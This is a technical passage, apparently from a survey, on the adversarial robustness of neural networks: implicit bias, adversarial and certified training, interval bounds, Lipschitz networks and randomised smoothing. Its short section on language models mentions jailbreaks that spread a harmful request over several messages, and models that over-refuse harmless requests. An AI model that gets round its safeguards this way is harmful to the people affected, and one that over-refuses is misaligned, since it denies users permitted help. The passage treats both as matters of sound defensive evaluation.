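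For a linear score $w\cdot x$, this tendency helps, because the shortest $w$ that gives every example a score of at least 1 also puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. With a hidden layer, small weights no longer guarantee a distant boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with $d$ perpendicular training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, half with each label. Two networks, each with one hidden neuron per training input, classify all of them with a score of exactly 1 or −1.

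| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector of neuron $i$ | $2x_i/d$ | $x_i/d$ |
| Bias of every neuron | −1 | 0 |
| ℓ2 change needed to flip an answer | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | at most 2.83 |

For $d=10{,}000$, the inputs have length 100, and the required change is 50 for the robust network and 2.83 for the other. In the robust network, the bias keeps each neuron off unless the input is close to that neuron's own training example. In the other network, every neuron but one is exactly at its threshold. An attacker who moves a positive example slightly towards all the negative ones turns on 5,000 neurons. Each lowers the score by 0.0004, and together they take it from 1 to −1.

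Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point has this weakness when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs and its bias is the sum of the same coefficients:

$$w_j=\sum_i c_{ij}x_i,\qquad b_j=\sum_i c_{ij}.$$

Since $x_i\cdot x_i=d$, a coefficient affects the neuron's response to its own example $d$ times as much as it affects the bias. The bias is therefore too small to keep the neuron far below its threshold.

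The attack on a positive example subtracts a small multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$. The first part of this move brings all neurons with negative output weights up to their thresholds, and the rest raises their combined contribution until the score reaches −1. The neurons with positive output weights cannot increase their contribution during the move. If each label makes up a fixed share of the $n$ examples, the perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The same vector, with its sign reversed for negative examples, works on every training input and on every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from that data. This could be one reason attacks transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

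The theorem covers training sets of at most $(d+1)/(3\rho+3)$ examples, where $\rho$ is the largest $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ between different inputs. For random inputs, this allows only about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments with random inputs and labels in up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the attack still worked with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples. It flipped the network's classification of every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of each training set. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

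### Accurate on new data but fragile

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs when the data form $k$ clusters. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud with a single label, and the cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples (but not exponentially many), every KKT point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the predicted label of almost all new inputs.

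A much more robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per cluster, with a bias that keeps the neuron off for inputs from other clusters, and changing the network's answer takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. The trained network behaves more like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. That classifier is sensitive to all $k$ centres, so an attacker can combine $k$ small effects. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is far more robust than using the trained network.

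The theorem doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so a network can have as many parameters as the law of robustness requires and still end up fragile. Changing the initial weights doesn't help either if gradient flow still reaches a small loss.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at realistic input sizes. With perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation 1 per coordinate, its condition allows even two clusters only when the input dimension $d$ exceeds about 1.4 million. If the noise is small enough that inputs lie at a distance of about 1 from their centres, 3,072 dimensions allow nine clusters. Photographs don't form a few tight clusters with perpendicular centres, so the theorem shows that the bias of gradient descent can cause fragility, but not how much of image classifiers' fragility this bias explains.

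### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether a different network would turn the same bias to advantage. They replaced the ReLU output of each hidden neuron with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^q}{\|w\|_2^{\,q-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU for $q=1$. Larger exponents suppress the response to inputs that point in a different direction from $w$.

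Suppose there are 100 clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, 50 with each label, and the network has one neuron pointing at each centre. An attacker adds 0.02 in the direction of each of the 50 centres with the other label, a change of length 0.14. With ordinary ReLU neurons, this lowers the score by $50\times0.02=1$, enough to cancel the original score. With $q=3$, the same change lowers the score by $50\times0.02^3=0.0004$.

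Min and Vidal proved that for $q\ge2$ and small enough noise, this network withstands changes of almost 0.71 on nearly all inputs. No network could do much better, because 0.71 is half the distance between two cluster centres. A ReLU network whose neurons point along the average of each class fails under changes of about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.1 with 100 clusters.

They conjectured that gradient flow from small random weights finds the averages when $q=1$ and the individual centres when $q$ is 3 or somewhat larger. They proved part of this for data consisting of the exact centres, covering an early phase of training in which the neurons are still small and change mostly in direction. Experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal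 proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust solutions with this activation on clustered data.

Larger exponents also made a two-layer network more robust when classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. But its neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theorem does not fully explain the gain.

### Slow progress towards a robust limit

Gradient flow can run forever, but real training has to stop. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied how fast gradient descent approaches a robust solution in about the simplest possible case. The inputs are single numbers, the training examples are −1 and 1 with labels of the same sign, and the network is

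$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2).$$

The best decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Gradient descent converges to it, but after $t$ steps the boundary is still off by an amount of order $1/\ln t$ for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5.

After a while, each neuron responds to only one of the examples, and the boundary is at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

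The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, because the exponential loss makes each step smaller as the scores grow. In more than 10% of the successful runs in the simulations, the numerator approached a constant of at least 1. For those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position requires a denominator of about 100, which takes more than $10^{40}$ steps.

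Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but it mainly affects the last few percent of the distance. With the same constant of 1, the boundary comes within 0.1 of its best position when the denominator reaches 10, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps at their step size. For a common way of choosing the starting weights, they also proved an explicit lower bound on the error that holds with some fixed probability, but this bound is never more than about 0.024 and shrinks as training continues. At least in this example, the result gives little reason to expect badly placed boundaries when the limit itself is robust.

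### Training against an attack

Ordinary training minimises the loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst allowed change to each example:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

In practice, each update of the weights works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples and give each one a starting change $\delta_i$, often a random one.
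2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move $\delta_i$ a little in the direction that raises the loss. For the ℓ∞ norm, this usually means moving every coordinate by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If $\delta_i$ now exceeds the radius $r$, bring it back to the nearest allowed change. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Hold the changes fixed and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples.

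With ten attack steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. Using a single attack step takes less computation but can make a network seem more robust than it is. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Goodfellow's team used one-step attacks to train networks that partly withstood such attacks, but Madry and colleagues found that attacks with several steps still broke them. Training against these stronger attacks gave better results.

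Step 4 ignores that the worst change depends on the weights. This is harmless if the attack finds the single worst change, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss at that change. If the attack finds only a weaker change, the update may lower the loss at that change while raising the maximum loss.

For a linear score $w\cdot x$, the worst ℓ∞ change within radius $r$ lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by exactly $r\|w\|_1$. Adversarial training with the logistic loss is then a convex problem in $w$, so every local minimum is global. A suitable gradient method can therefore get as close as desired to the lowest possible robust training loss.

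Neither part of this argument holds for deep networks. Finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard in general, and the loss is not convex in the weights. No general theorem guarantees that adversarial training finds a robust network when one exists, so proofs about it rely on simplified data and networks.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while accuracy under attack on training images keeps rising. The usual remedy is to use the version of the network saved at the peak.

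In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the decline to training images that a given network cannot learn to classify robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starts, and examined each network at its peak. All 60 networks of the small MobileNet-V2 design misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 5,217 for the larger ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, the largest design.

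The number depends so strongly on the network that mislabelled or unreadable images cannot account for most of it. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent some of the features needed for robust classification. However, the number of images that all 60 networks classified correctly did not grow with network size. It was 19,385 for MobileNet-V2 and 16,397 for WRN-34-10, so the larger networks also differed more from one another in which images they learned.

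In their theoretical model, each input consists of several patches, one with the class signal and the others with random noise. In most training examples, the signal points in a direction that the network can detect. In a few (at most on the order of $\log d$), it points in a direction to which the network's weights must stay perpendicular, so the network can reduce its loss on these examples only by memorising their noise patches. Lee and Chung prove that the memorised noise can eventually overpower the useful signal, which makes the network fail on new inputs that it could have classified.

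The theorem concerns adversarial distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a robust network (the teacher) assigns to each class. If the teacher gives both classes a probability of 1/2 on an example that the student cannot learn, the student's loss is lowest at a score of 0, so training does not push it to memorise the noise. If the teacher strongly favours one class, lowering the loss requires a large score, which the student can produce only by memorising the noise. Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to using a teacher that gives the labelled class a probability of 1 on every example.

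This could explain why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. In Lee and Chung's experiments on images, the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable examples predicted the student's robustness well. A student overfitted less when it learned from an earlier version of the same network, saved at its peak, but more when it learned from a version saved at the end of training.

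The model is still far from ordinary practice. It has two layers and a cubic activation function, and the adversary can change only the signal patch. Limited data probably contribute too, since Raghunathan and colleagues made gains with extra images.

### Measured robustness and its predicted ceiling

Measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has risen from 45.8% for the network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained without extra images to 73.71% for the current leader on RobustBench. Researchers used different attacks to measure robust accuracy over time, so the exact gain is uncertain.

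The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which examines how robustness grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The researchers extrapolated curves fitted to these relationships and predicted that robust accuracy would grow slowly, even with much larger training runs, and level off at about 90%.

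They also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer looked like their original class. This is consistent with the finding of Yang and colleagues that training images of different classes are too far apart for an adversary to make them identical, because an altered image of a frog can stop looking like a frog without matching any other image in the dataset.

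The 90% figure extrapolates from current training methods, and the human study was small. Neither the 90% figure nor Zhang and Evans's estimate of 82% is a proven limit, and a different training method could produce a different curve.

An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the test, so adding attacks can lower a fixed network's measured robust accuracy on a fixed test set but cannot raise it. A network may score well because its gradients lead the attack in poor directions, even though other small changes to the image would cause a misclassification. Evaluators therefore adapt attacks to a network's design.

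### Language models

Developers also use adversarial training to make language models refuse harmful requests when someone words them to get past the model's safeguards. The formula above needs a set of allowed changes, but there is no agreed set for text. Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a translation or a complete rewording can preserve it. Counting changed words or characters therefore doesn't separate harmless changes from important ones, whereas a small ℓ∞ radius roughly does so for photographs.

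One way to train a language model against adversarial prompts is to use prompts that people or automated searches have found to work against it. These attacks are realistic, but searching through text is slow because a word cannot change by a small amount. Another way is to alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Gradients work well on embeddings, and a norm can measure the size of each change. However, the altered embeddings may not correspond to any actual text, and a reworded request may lie far outside the radius used in training.

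Both approaches can make the attacks used in training, and similar ones, succeed less often. Attackers who adapt to the trained model can still find prompts that work, for example by spreading a request over several messages. A model can also lower the success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so evaluators need to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Robust error has no definite value for a language model without an agreed set of changes, and a reported success rate applies only to the attacks the evaluators tried.

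## Training networks whose robustness can be proved

After adversarial training, a verifier must still prove that the network is robust, and it may run out of time if the network is large. Certified training shapes the network so that a fast proof succeeds on as many inputs as possible. Some methods compute bounds on the values in every layer and train the network to keep those bounds narrow. Others build the network from layers that cannot enlarge distances, which guarantees before training that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

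### Interval propagation

Interval propagation starts from an interval for each input coordinate and computes one for every neuron, layer by layer. If the intervals for a neuron's inputs have midpoints $c_i$ and half-widths $\rho_i$, then its weighted sum, with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, lies within $\sum_i|w_i|\rho_i$ of $b+\sum_i w_ic_i$. Applying ReLU to the two endpoints of this range gives the interval for the neuron's output. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

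The network ReLU$(x)$ + ReLU$(-x)$, which computes $|x|$, shows what the method loses. For inputs in $[-1,1]$:

1. The hidden neurons receive $x$ and $-x$, and both lie in $[-1,1]$.
2. ReLU turns each of these intervals into $[0,1]$.
3. The output neuron adds them, which gives $[0,2]$.

The true range is $[0,1]$. An output of 2 would require $x=1$ and $x=-1$ at once, but the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

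A classifier is provably robust on an image if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all other scores. Ordinary training rarely produces networks that pass this test. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 has an interval between its bounds ten times as wide as those of its inputs, so five such layers can widen the intervals 100,000 times.

### Linear bounds

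Bounds that are linear functions of the input preserve some of the lost information. If a ReLU receives a number $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\max(0,z)\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Together the bounds enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. In the $|x|$ network, the upper bounds are ReLU$(x)\le(x+1)/2$ and ReLU$(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. Adding them cancels $x$ and gives an upper bound of exactly 1.

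In a deep network, fast methods keep one lower line per neuron, such as $0$ or $z$, and work backwards from the output. They replace each neuron in the last hidden layer by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, then repeat this for each earlier layer. The result is a linear function of the input, whose worst value over an ℓ∞ region is easy to compute.

### The barrier for single neurons

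In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many verifiers of this kind cannot give a better bound than a linear programme that uses the full triangle for every ReLU. They also proved that verifiers that solve dual versions of the problem have the same limit.

A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 illustrates the limit. Let its output be $y_1+y_2$, where

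$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The true maximum of $y_1+y_2$ is 2, but the triangle relaxation allows it to reach 3. Each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so the relaxation gives only the bound $y_1+y_2\le x_1+2$, which equals 3 when $x_1=1$. At $x=(1,0)$, for example, each neuron outputs 1, but its triangle allows values up to 1.5.

To find out how much this matters, Salman's team solved the linear programmes exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows their bounds on the robust error of two MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

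| | Adversarial training | Training on a linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 3.33% | 4.09% |
| Error under a gradient attack | 15.86% | 13.39% |
| Range from an exact solver with a one-hour limit | 16.25–34.37% | 14.45% |
| Upper bound from the full triangles | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Upper bound from a fast linear method | 71.34% | 18.32% |

Even the best triangle bound is at least 27 points too high for the adversarially trained network, but it is within 3 points of the true value for the other network. The barrier therefore limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, though training can produce networks on which it has little effect.

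### Beyond the triangle

The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of each neuron, which treats the ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs. In the two-input example, the smallest convex regions then give $y_1\le1+x_2$ and $y_2\le1-x_2$, so $y_1+y_2\le2$, which is the exact bound. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

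Other verifiers relax several neurons together. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe this as prohibitively costly, and it is not always exact either. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of the two hidden neurons in the $|x|$ network. At least one of them is always zero, but the smallest convex region containing all possible pairs also contains $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Suppose the next layers compute

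$$-|a-b|-|a+b-1|.$$

This equals −1 for every pair the network can produce, but 0 at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Even a perfect joint relaxation of each layer therefore cannot prove that the output is negative. Branch and bound can prove it by treating positive and negative $x$ as separate cases.

### Turning a bound into a training loss

Any of these bounds can be used to compute a training loss. For each example, the program bounds every score over the allowed changes to the input. It then computes the usual loss using the lower bound on the correct score and the upper bounds on the other scores, as if an adversary could reach all of these values at once.

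The certified loss is at least as large as the loss after any allowed change to the input, so a low value proves that the network is robust on that example. The loss that adversarial training minimises can be lower than the worst-case loss, so it does not provide such a proof. Developers usually begin with a radius near zero and increase it during training, because the intervals in an untrained network are very wide.

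### What intervals cannot prove

Take three training points at −2, 0 and 2, where the correct output is negative, positive and negative. The function $1-|x|$ has the right sign everywhere within a distance of 1 from each point. For inputs between $-r$ and $r$, however, interval propagation only shows that the output is at least $1-2r$, so the proof at 0 fails from $r=0.5$. A network with two hidden layers does much better:

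$$1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(100(1+x))\big)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(100(1-x))\big).$$

For $x$ between −0.99 and 0.99, both inner ReLUs output at least 1. Both outer ReLUs therefore output exactly 0, and the output interval contains only the number 1. This proves that the network is robust to perturbations of up to 0.99 at the point 0, and the same holds at the other two points.

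Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no ReLU network closes the remaining gap. Because networks are continuous, one that has the right sign at every distance below 1 must output zero at both −1 and 1. By following the network's operations one at a time, they showed that the computed interval also contains zero for some range of inputs strictly between −1 and 1. The true outputs there are positive, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this.

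The limit is much stricter for networks with only one hidden layer. If points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each, interval propagation cannot prove robustness at radius $\alpha$ for $\lceil2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, however many neurons the layer has. For $\alpha=0.5$, the limit applies from nine points onward. This happens because the function has to turn at every point, and a ReLU that has switched on stays on for all points farther along. The slopes of these neurons cancel in the true output, but the interval's width depends on the sum of their absolute values.

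For deep networks, it is doubtful that such limits help explain why certified accuracy on photographs is so far below ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues suggest they do. Their general theorem concerns a radius of half the distance between classes, but the usual radius on CIFAR-10 is only about 15% of the smallest such distance that Yang and colleagues measured. According to Jovanović and colleagues, Baader and colleagues also proved that networks suited to interval proofs can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

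### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Tighter bounds prove more about a fixed network, but they can make worse training losses. Jovanović and colleagues found this at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 when they trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound. They measured each bound's tightness by how many images it certified across a range of radii on a separate, ordinarily trained network.

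| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox method uses linear bounds except at ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative, and it can prove everything that intervals can. The best network for hBox must be at least as good as the best one for intervals, but training with hBox failed to find it.

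Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. A tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. CROWN, for example, uses the lower line $0$ if $u\le-l$ and the line $z$ otherwise. With $l=-1$, raising $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01 drops the computed lower bound on the neuron's output from 0 to −1. The loss can also be sensitive because, after substitution through several layers, a bound can depend on the weights in such a complicated way that the gradient soon becomes inaccurate as the weights change. DeepZ is sensitive but has no jumps, and intervals have neither problem.

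Their experiments on several datasets and networks fit this explanation, but they could not test each property in isolation because changing a bound to improve one property often made another worse.

One remedy is to start with a loss based on linear bounds and shift gradually to intervals, as the CROWN-IBP training method does. Later methods first find an adversarial example, then propagate intervals only from a small box around it. A box with a tenth of the radius of the full region of allowed changes gives much narrower intervals, so the network loses less accuracy in controlling them. Because the loss no longer covers every allowed change, a branch-and-bound verifier is needed to prove robustness after training.

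### Layers that cannot enlarge distances

An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, leaves the length of every vector unchanged. If every layer combines an orthogonal matrix with an activation whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the network also has $L\le1$. A single run of the network then certifies an ℓ2 radius of $m/\sqrt2$, where $m$ is the margin. The product of the layers' norms is a very loose bound on $L$ for ordinary networks, but it is much tighter here because orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally.

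The activation function also affects how steep a network can be when its matrices have norm 1. To give both matrices in the $|x|$ network a norm of 1, we must divide each by $\sqrt2$, which shrinks the output to $|x|/2$. Half the slope is lost because ReLU sets one of the two numbers to zero. An activation that sorts pairs of numbers avoids this loss. It turns $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$ into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ then gives exactly $|x|$. A residual layer, which adds its input to its output, can also keep the full slope with ReLU, since $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$.

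Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to keep a weight matrix $W$ orthogonal during training:

- Add a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ to the loss. This is simple, but in practice the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal.
- Compute $W$ from unconstrained parameters $\theta$ with a formula such as $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. For a 2×2 matrix it gives a rotation. The program has to evaluate the formula at every training step.
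- Start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step, so that it never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices.

For two classes, limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 need not reduce robustness. Any classifier can use the signed distance from the input to its decision boundary as its score. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, assigns the same classes and certifies the full distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output function with $L\le1$, but nobody has extended it to several outputs.

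Training still has to find such a function with large margins. A common loss therefore subtracts $\sqrt2\,r$ from the correct class's score before comparing it with the other scores, which favors margins large enough to certify the radius $r$.

Requiring every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is stricter than necessary. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) constrain a whole residual block at once, which gives its inner layers more freedom. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over an earlier design on 121 tabular datasets. Transformers are harder to adapt because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

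### LipNeXt

Networks with orthogonal layers were long too small for large datasets and too slow to train on them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. At each training step, they multiply each matrix by a small rotation, $\exp(A)$, which they replace with $I+A+A^2/2$ when $A$ is small enough. In two dimensions, this approximation lengthens vectors by at most about 2 parts in 10 million per step. The errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

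Image networks also have to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. According to a theorem in the paper, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, in which case it merely shifts the image.

The published proof assumes an equality without justifying it, and the theorem fails for very large kernels (the kernel is the grid of weights). For example, the kernel $\tfrac12(1,1,1,-1)$ preserves all distances on a row of four pixels that wraps around at the ends, although it has four nonzero weights. The theorem does hold for kernels up to about half the image's width. To preserve distances, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A short kernel with two or more nonzero weights cannot meet this condition,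 because some shift makes only its first and last nonzero weights overlap, and their product is not zero.

LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The next table compares the certified accuracy of LipNeXt and the best earlier networks on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

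| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| *With generated images:* | | | | | |
| BRO layers | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
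| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt gained more from extra data than from extra parameters. Without generated images, quadrupling its size lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter version raised its certified accuracy by 11.6 points at a radius of 108/255. When a much smaller network with BRO layers is trained with the same kind of extra data, its certified accuracy is less than a point below LipNeXt's at every radius.

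On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
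| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet. At the smaller radius, it beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only 0.5 when BRONet does. The progress at radius 1 is clearer, although the comparison includes only one earlier network, which is small. The smaller radius also allows only weak attacks on images of this size. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly across the image, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of one of its 255 steps.

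### Comparing certificates in different norms

The results for orthogonal layers use the ℓ2 norm, while bound propagation usually targets ℓ∞ changes, so the percentages are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, however, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255, so the largest LipNeXt network has a certified ℓ∞ accuracy of at least 55.8% at that radius. In the 2026 verification competition, a network trained for easy verification reached 66.04% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255, but its verifier could take up to 1,000 seconds per image, whereas LipNeXt needs only one run of the network.

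Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is far less useful, because an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees only an ℓ2 radius of 2/255, far below the radii in the table. To cover the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate would have to reach 1.74, about four times the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Other proofs also have difficulty at 8/255, where the small certified network on RobustBench has less than half the leader's measured robust accuracy.

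### What the proofs leave out

A certificate covers only changes that fall within its radius, measured in its norm. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full range looks harmless, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 13/255, so none of the certificates above covers it. Small rotations and shifts can also exceed these limits.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of a Lipschitz-based certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks produced adversarial examples within that radius for a larger share of the images.

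One source of such errors is the power method, which estimates a matrix's norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The estimate starts too low and rises toward the true value. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 1, a vector halfway between them gives an estimate of 2.24 in the first step and 2.86 in the second. Stopping after the first step makes the certified radius 34% too large. LipNeXt avoids the power method, but Hu and colleagues trained it in bfloat16, which rounds numbers by up to 0.4%. Its guarantee therefore depends on how much rounding disturbs the orthogonal matrices and the scores.

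A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which is possible because the test images are labeled. Someone using the network on a new image has no label to check the answer against. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for the smaller radius misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet test images, and any of these wrong answers with a large enough margin still receives a valid certificate.

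## Proving robustness by averaging over random noise

Bound propagation and orthogonal layers both use a network's weights to prove robustness. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size or design. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network gives most often. If $f$ is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

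$$g(x)=\text{the class } c \text{ with the largest }\Pr[f(x+\eta)=c],$$

where each coordinate of the noise $\eta$ is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

A small change to $x$ moves the centre of the noise only slightly, so the noisy inputs keep nearly the same distribution and the probability of each class cannot change much. Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to derive a guarantee from this, using inequalities from the theory of data privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius around $x$ within which the class probabilities alone guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

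### The radius and its proof

Suppose there are two classes, and the winning class $a$ has probability $q>1/2$ under the noise. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse function. Then no ℓ2 change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $q=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

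The proof identifies the worst network consistent with $q$. Fix a change $\delta$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs to which the network gives the answer $a$. This set has probability $q$ when the noise is centred at $x$. How small can its probability be when the centre is $x+\delta$? At any point $z$, the shifted density divided by the original one is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

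which grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$. The shifted probability is therefore smallest when $A$ consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Any other set of probability $q$ has some part beyond this boundary, and exchanging that part for an equally probable one on the near side lowers the shifted probability.

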